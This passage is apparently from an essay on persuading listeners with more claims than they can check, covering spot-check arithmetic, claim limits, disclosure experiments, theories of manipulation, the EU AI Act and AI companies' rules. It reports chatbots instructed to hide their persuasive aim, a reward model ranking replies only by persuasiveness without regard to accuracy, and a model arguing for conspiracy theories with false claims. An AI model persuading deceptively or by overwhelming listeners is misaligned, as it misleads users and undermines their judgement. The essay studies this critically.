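A false claim found in a random check is much stronger evidence of carelessness than one example an opponent found by searching the whole list. Suppose again that a speaker is equally likely to be careful, with 4% of claims false, or careless, with 29.7% false. Three random checks are 5.7 times as likely to find at least one false claim if the speaker is careless, so such a find should raise the listener's estimate that the speaker is careless from 50% to about 85%. If all three claims are true, the estimate falls only to 28%.

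On these numbers, the listener should expect about a quarter of the unchecked claims to be wrong. Most are probably still true, but she doesn't know which, so each should persuade her less than it did before. The kind of mistake also matters, because even careful people sometimes get a year wrong, while an invented report suggests that the speaker doesn't check anything.

Three spot checks at ten minutes each take half an hour, more than three times as long as the average conversation in the British experiments. They also can't detect a speaker who misleads by selecting only true facts, because every claim will pass.

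### Limits on claims and time

Organisers can make checking easier by limiting how many claims each speaker makes. Giving the opponent more time does little on its own. If a speaker makes 20 claims and each takes five minutes to rebut, doubling the opponent's time from ten minutes to twenty still leaves 16 unanswered. If each side could make only two claims, the opponent could answer both in the original ten minutes.

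The argument for such a limit is arithmetical, but the limit has a serious drawback, because some true conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence. In the earlier example, ten independent reports on free bus travel justified a belief of 86%, but a speaker limited to three of them could justify only 63%. A speaker with a single dramatic falsehood would lose nothing. The limit therefore favours cases that can be made in one sentence, and it would have weakened Miller's list of evidence against creationism.

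Speakers can recover some of the loss by combining their evidence. "Attendance rose in 60 of the 100 towns that tried it" is one claim, and in the earlier example it justified a belief of about 88%. It is also easier to check for selection than ten success stories, because it gives the total. But someone has to collect the figures from all 100 towns first, and a small campaign may not be able to.

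A limit on claims also requires someone to count them. Counting involves judgement, so a moderator could use the rule against a speaker he dislikes, and speakers would learn to pack several assertions into one. A program could count a chatbot's claims, but a limit would remove accurate claims along with inaccurate ones.

### Writing, sources and slower replies

A written exchange removes the time limit that makes a gallop work in a live debate. The opponent can look things up, and readers can go back to a claim that a listener would have missed. Schmid and Betsch found benefits from rebuttal in both a radio recording and written versions, but they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* found only limited evidence on what an effective comment under an online video should look like.

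Writing has drawbacks. It also removes the limit on how much the speaker can say, as the long reports to curl showed, and fewer people read a long exchange than watch a debate. If Horne was right that people prefer short objections to long answers, a written format favours whichever side can state its case more briefly.

Requiring a source beside each claim reduces the work of finding the evidence, but not of reading it. This would probably help a checker more than an ordinary listener, because most people will not open 22 links, and a row of links may make a message look stronger whether or not they support it. A model may also cite a real report that doesn't contain the figure attributed to it, though a program could test for that if the reports are public. The rule also disadvantages people whose knowledge comes from experience, such as a bus driver who knows which routes run empty, because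 they may have nothing to link to.

Slower and shorter replies reduce persuasion. The models held to human speed were 4.2 points less persuasive. But this defence slows true claims as much as false ones, and it makes users wait.

### Telling people that a chatbot means to persuade them

Disclosure tells listeners more about the speaker without changing the claims. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required that users be told when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the requirement took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* to test whether such a notice protects people and whether a fuller one protects them better.

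The experiment included 1,500 British adults, each given one of 60 policies chosen because they had produced fairly large effects in earlier research. A chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra argued for the policy over two to six rounds, using the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues, which included an instruction to hide its aim. A computer assigned participants to see no notice, a label saying that they were talking to an AI, or the label plus a statement that the chatbot would try to change their opinion. The fullest notice named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice each participant had seen.

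| | No notice | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Rise in agreement (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Claims per conversation | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

(The claims per conversation are calculated from the totals for each group.)

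The AI label made no detectable difference (adjusted gap 0.06 points, interval about −2 to 2). Participants probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot, since at least 98% of every group said so afterwards. Almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Stating the purpose reduced the rise by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies.

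The rises are changes from before to after the conversation, and the experiment had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation. If ratings would have risen by two points anyway (an invented figure), the true effect fell by about 60%, from 10.6 points to 4.3, rather than by half.

These conversations contained 12,681 claims. People who knew the purpose heard slightly more claims than the others, at the same accuracy, but changed their views half as much. They also reported arguing back more in their heads. So the same number of claims can have very different effects depending on what listeners believe about the source. Under Bayes' rule, listeners should give less weight to claims that an advocate has chosen, though the experiment doesn't show whether people discounted them by the right amount.

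It also doesn't show whether disclosure helps people tell true claims from false ones. Nearly 96% of the claims were accurate, so people were mostly resisting correct information. Disclosure would presumably weaken a health department's sound case as much as a campaign's poor one. Participants who saw the full notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. They may have been reacting partly to the instruction to conceal the purpose, so a chatbot without that instruction might provoke a weaker reaction.

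The effect might weaken in ordinary use, once people have seen the same notice many times. About a fifth of those who saw the full notice did not correctly recall it minutes later. The effect also depends on the campaign describing its purpose honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the model would try to change their minds made little difference, perhaps because that warning was less explicit.

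### Help that does not teach people to check

The other defence is to give listeners a chatbot. In each of three sessions in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people judged four news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web, and then judged new items unaided. They judged news better with the chatbot's help, and those who had started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time during the conversations. But by the end of the study, they did worse on new items without the chatbot.

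The 15.3-point decline on new items came almost entirely from fake ones, while people recognised real ones about as well as before. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better test of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so people may have lost no skill, but they clearly didn't gain much. The study had no comparison group that did the same task and never used a chatbot, so any decline could be due to dependence on the chatbot, tiredness or harder items.

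The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because before the study the researchers had removed the six of their 55 news items that it misjudged. Real users would see some of its mistakes, and people who accept corrections this readily would presumably accept some wrong ones.

A chatbot that asks guiding questions may be a better design. When the chatbot did this, people did slightly worse during the conversation but better on fake items afterwards. The correlation with later performance was 0.29, from only a few dozen data points, so this finding is still tentative and needs follow-up. If it holds, a chatbot that teaches people to check will be slower and more annoying than one that gives the answer, and users may not choose it.

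## When persuading by number of claims counts as manipulation

A limit on the number of claims or a compulsory notice restricts what speakers may do. Such rules are easier to defend if making more claims than listeners can check wrongs those listeners, and people disagree about whether it does.

One side holds that a speaker who offers reasons and evidence treats the listener as someone able to judge them, and that offering a thirtieth reason is as respectful as offering the first. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, and a list of reasons looks like rational persuasion. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) includes an example that supports this side. Someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has made it clear that the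 arguments are unwelcome. Noggle thinks the speaker is trying too hard to influence the person but doesn't seem to be manipulating them. It also seems disrespectful to withhold true and relevant claims because an audience might not cope with them.

The other side holds that reasons help a listener judge only if she has the time and knowledge to weigh them. Suppose a landlord hands a tenant an accurate 90-page contract and gives her one minute to sign it. She has all the information but still has to guess whether the landlord is honest. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with expert persuaders, the models made about 37 claims in conversations that typically lasted around 14 minutes, or roughly one claim every 23 seconds. Few people can assess a claim that quickly, even though most can read it.

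The models' lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). This could be because they were more easily overloaded or because they had more to learn.

The disagreement is partly about what to judge. Defenders of long lists judge each claim, while their critics judge the whole list and the time allowed for it. The one-minute deadline wrongs the tenant even if every line of the contract is unobjectionable. Deciding when a long list becomes manipulation requires an account of what manipulation is.

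### Four ways to draw the line

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986, published as a book in 2005) distinguishes bullshitting from lying by the speaker's attitude to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. A bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose without caring whether it is true, so some of it may well be true. On this account, bullshitting depends on how the speaker chose the claims, not on how many there are. But indifference to truth makes a long list quicker to produce, because the speaker skips the checking.

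This is hard to apply to a chatbot because people disagree about whether a language model can care about anything, but the people who set it up can. The reward model in the 2025 experiments ranked replies only by how much it predicted they would change the user's mind, without regard to their accuracy. An operator who uses such a procedure and ignores its error rate is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, whether or not the model can care about truth.

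The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1967 lectures, later published as *Logic and Conversation*, that people in conversation normally expect each other to follow certain maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to the point and be clear. Grice doubted that "no more" was needed, because saying too much might just waste time. But he thought it might also mislead listeners who assumed that the extra information had some particular point.

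Grice's maxims explain how a list of truths can mislead. A listener who assumes that a cooperative speaker mentions only what matters will give some weight to every item, including the irrelevant ones. But Grice was describing how people understand one another, and breaking a maxim isn't always wrong. For example, someone who bores people with more detail than they need breaks a maxim without manipulating anyone.

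Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The standard is a matter of degree, and he intends it to be objective, so a listener who feels well informed may still have been manipulated. That matters here because listeners in the British experiments did not notice which claims were false.

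Sunstein thinks it is hard to complain of manipulation when someone is just providing the facts. In a footnote he makes an exception for disclosures that fix people's attention on one of many aspects of a situation. One example is a warning that a risk will triple, when it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is accurate, but it relies on people reacting to the word "triple" without asking how large the risk is. So for Sunstein, a list of facts counts as persuasion only if the speaker presents it fairly enough.

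Noggle's survey covers many more accounts, and they have different implications for a long list:

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | What follows for a long list |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | People are unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it | The list is in plain view, but its purpose or its omissions may not be |
| Trickery | It gives people faulty beliefs, emotions, patterns of attention or reasons | A true list can do this by drawing attention to minor points |
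| Pressure | It makes refusing costly, as nagging does | Volume matters only if people give in to make it stop |
| Negligence | The speaker disregards whether the method shows people real reasons | A speaker who picks claims only for their effect is manipulative, even if most are true |

The philosopher Michael Klenk's negligence account resembles Frankfurt's idea, but it concerns reasons and not only truth. Other philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, then asking whether that kind of influence is objectionable. This is a practical way to compare speakers who all make many claims.

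### A debater, two chatbots and a doctor

Suppose a debater makes 20 weak points in ten minutes to an audience that takes no notes. Claudia Mills, one of the philosophers in Noggle's survey, describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A debater who knows the points are weak and hopes that nobody will have time to notice fits this description. If he thinks they are good, he is mistaken but not manipulative on Mills's account. Klenk might still call him negligent if he never considered whether they were any good.

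Whether this case counts as manipulation therefore depends on the speaker's intent, and pace determines how well the trick works. The same 20 points in a leaflet would be just as insincere, but readers would have time to see through them. The charge of manipulation largely doesn't apply in debates before a trained judge, because both teams know the convention and agreed to compete under it. Noggle similarly says that misdirection in games may not be wrong at all.

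Suppose a chatbot gives a user 30 accurate claims in favour of free bus travel, each with a source, and nothing against it. Checking the claims wouldn't help the user much, because it would take five hours at ten minutes a claim and every claim would pass. In Grice's terms, the chatbot has said too much in favour of the policy and too little overall, because someone deciding whether to support it also needs the facts against it.

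Whether presenting many claims is manipulative depends on how they were selected and whether the user knows it. A user who asks for the best case for a policy expects one-sided claims. The same 30 claims would mislead her if she had asked whether the policy works, because she would take them as a fair sample of the evidence.

The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge matters. Stating the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its influence. Alan Strudler, another philosopher whom Noggle cites, thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. By that test, about half of the chatbot's influence was manipulative. This estimate is rough because people may have been reacting partly to the chatbot's instructions to conceal its aim.

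**The inaccurate chatbot.** If ten of the 30 claims are false, the inaccuracy alone makes the persuasion manipulative on almost every account. The user acquires false beliefs that reflecting on the claims cannot correct. Checking does help here, since three random checks would find at least one false claim about 70% of the time. But the user has little reason to check if nothing seems wrong.

It is less clear who is manipulating the user. An operator who knows that a third of the claims are false and leaves the chatbot running is at least indifferent to truth. One who had good reason to think the claims were accurate has misled the user by accident. This would still be manipulation under trickery accounts based on whether the resulting belief is faulty, but not under those based on what the influencer thought. The user is equally misinformed either way, so what the operator knew matters more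 for blame than for protecting users.

A doctor spends 40 minutes telling a patient about an operation, including every known risk and benefit and the alternatives. The patient may remember very little of it. On most accounts this isn't manipulation, however many claims the doctor makes, because manipulation requires an intention to influence and the doctor isn't steering the patient towards a decision. The briefing may still fail as a basis for consent, because the patient has to understand the information. Whether she does depends on the pace and on whether she can interrupt, take notes home and come back with questions.

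In the drug commercial experiments, adding trivial side effects to serious ones made people rate the side effects as less severe overall. The doctor's case would be much worse if the doctor read out the full list, including headaches and dry mouth, to exploit this effect and get the patient to accept a drug. The briefing would be complete, accurate and balanced, but it would be manipulative because the doctor would be using its completeness to play down a serious risk.

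This case best supports the view that true claims can take away someone's ability to judge. But the doctor would be hiding the serious risk on purpose, and mumbling it or putting it in small print would undermine the patient's rights in the same way. Across the four cases, a large number of claims makes bad intent, selection and haste more effective, but it doesn't turn an honest, unhurried speaker into a manipulator.

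### The objection that every advocate selects

Leaving out facts that don't help one's case is not in itself manipulation. Almost all honest advocates do it, including barristers, charities and parents arguing for a bedtime, and no speaker can say everything.

Noggle discusses a similar defence of nudges, the small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forcing them. Defenders argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so choosing which food cannot be manipulative. Noggle replies by describing a man on a crowded train, where passengers are bound to bump into one another. The man deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. Similarly, having to leave something out doesn't excuse speakers for leaving out whatever would have changed the listener's mind.

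Selection isn't always misleading, though. Suppose a campaigner lists 30 towns where school attendance rose after buses became free. The list fairly reflects the evidence if attendance rose in 90 of the 100 towns that tried the policy, but it is misleading if attendance rose in only those 30. The campaigner selected in both cases, but only in the second would people feel cheated when they learned about the other 70 towns. Sunstein thinks a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation.

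Advocacy is also easiest to defend when listeners know that the speaker is an advocate and can readily hear the other side. Sunstein observes that everyone knows a car company wants to sell cars, and that present conventions accept advertisements that don't exactly appeal to deliberation. In court, each side has an advocate, so one supplies what the other leaves out. A user alone with a chatbot has no opposing advocate, and may not know that the chatbot is acting as one. Making 30 claims instead of three is still advocacy, but listeners are less likely to notice what is missing.

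A notice may not be enough to make manipulation acceptable. Sunstein concludes that consent can justify manipulating someone but transparency cannot. Someone who asks a chatbot to make the case for free buses has agreed to hear one side, while someone who scrolls past a notice has agreed to much less and may soon forget what it said.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a practice must meet four conditions at once:

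- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

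The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are heavy.

The article does not address the number of claims. Its phrase about impairing an informed decision comes close to the complaint that people cannot judge what they have no time to assess, but a long list of claims would also have to involve one of the banned techniques. The inaccurate chatbot could meet that condition if its false claims amounted to a deceptive technique. It is less clear whether the accurate chatbot could. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, includes misdirection among the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques. Listing many minor facts to draw attention away from an important one might count as misdirection,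 but that would be a stretch for a ban that authorities should read narrowly.

The ban also doesn't require an intent to deceive. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reads the guidelines as requiring only that the system use the techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that intention is unnecessary. Sunstein, by contrast, insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator. The European approach suits a chatbot trained only to be persuasive, since the training might produce manipulative techniques that nobody asked for.

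The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion. According to DLA Piper, a system may appeal to people's feelings as well as their reason if it also tells them what it is trying to do and how it works. A chatbot that states its purpose, like the one with the fullest notice in the disclosure experiment, would seem to qualify, but one instructed to hide its aim would not. Wiggin, a third firm, also lists whether the system is designed to undermine autonomy, whether it complies with other laws, and whether the user consented. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that using AI to tailor advertisements to someone's preferences is not inherently manipulative.

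Most political persuasion would probably fall outside the ban anyway, because the harm must be significant. Arthur Cox's summary mentions physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and being persuaded to support free buses does not obviously cause any of these. A chatbot that used 30 claims, a third of them false, to persuade someone to stop taking medication would be a much clearer case. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

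### The AI companies' rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules that bear on persuasion, and they locate the problem in different places.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of dangerous ability in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when it dropped the category and left the matter mainly to its rules for customers and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec allowed general persuasive political content, but not content that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group. They also prohibited models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as forms of steering. A model that gave 30 one-sided claims to someone who had asked a neutral question would break that rule, but one that wrote a one-sided list for the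 general public at a campaign's request probably would not.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closest to the philosophers' accounts. Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution treats selective emphasis and technically true statements as possible forms of deception, so it covers the accurate chatbot when Claude speaks for itself. It doesn't treat writing a persuasive essay at a user's request as dishonest.

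Rules like these describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always argued for the theory when told to, often with false claims, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a threshold by results. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The framework therefore doesn't need a list of manipulative techniques. A model that had these effects by making 40 claims in a conversation would reach the threshold, as would one that had them through flattery. Ordinary campaigning would fall far below it.

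None of the three companies' documents limits how many claims a model may make. OpenAI's advice on reply length is about being useful without wasting the reader's time, so a model could follow it and still make more claims than anyone would check.
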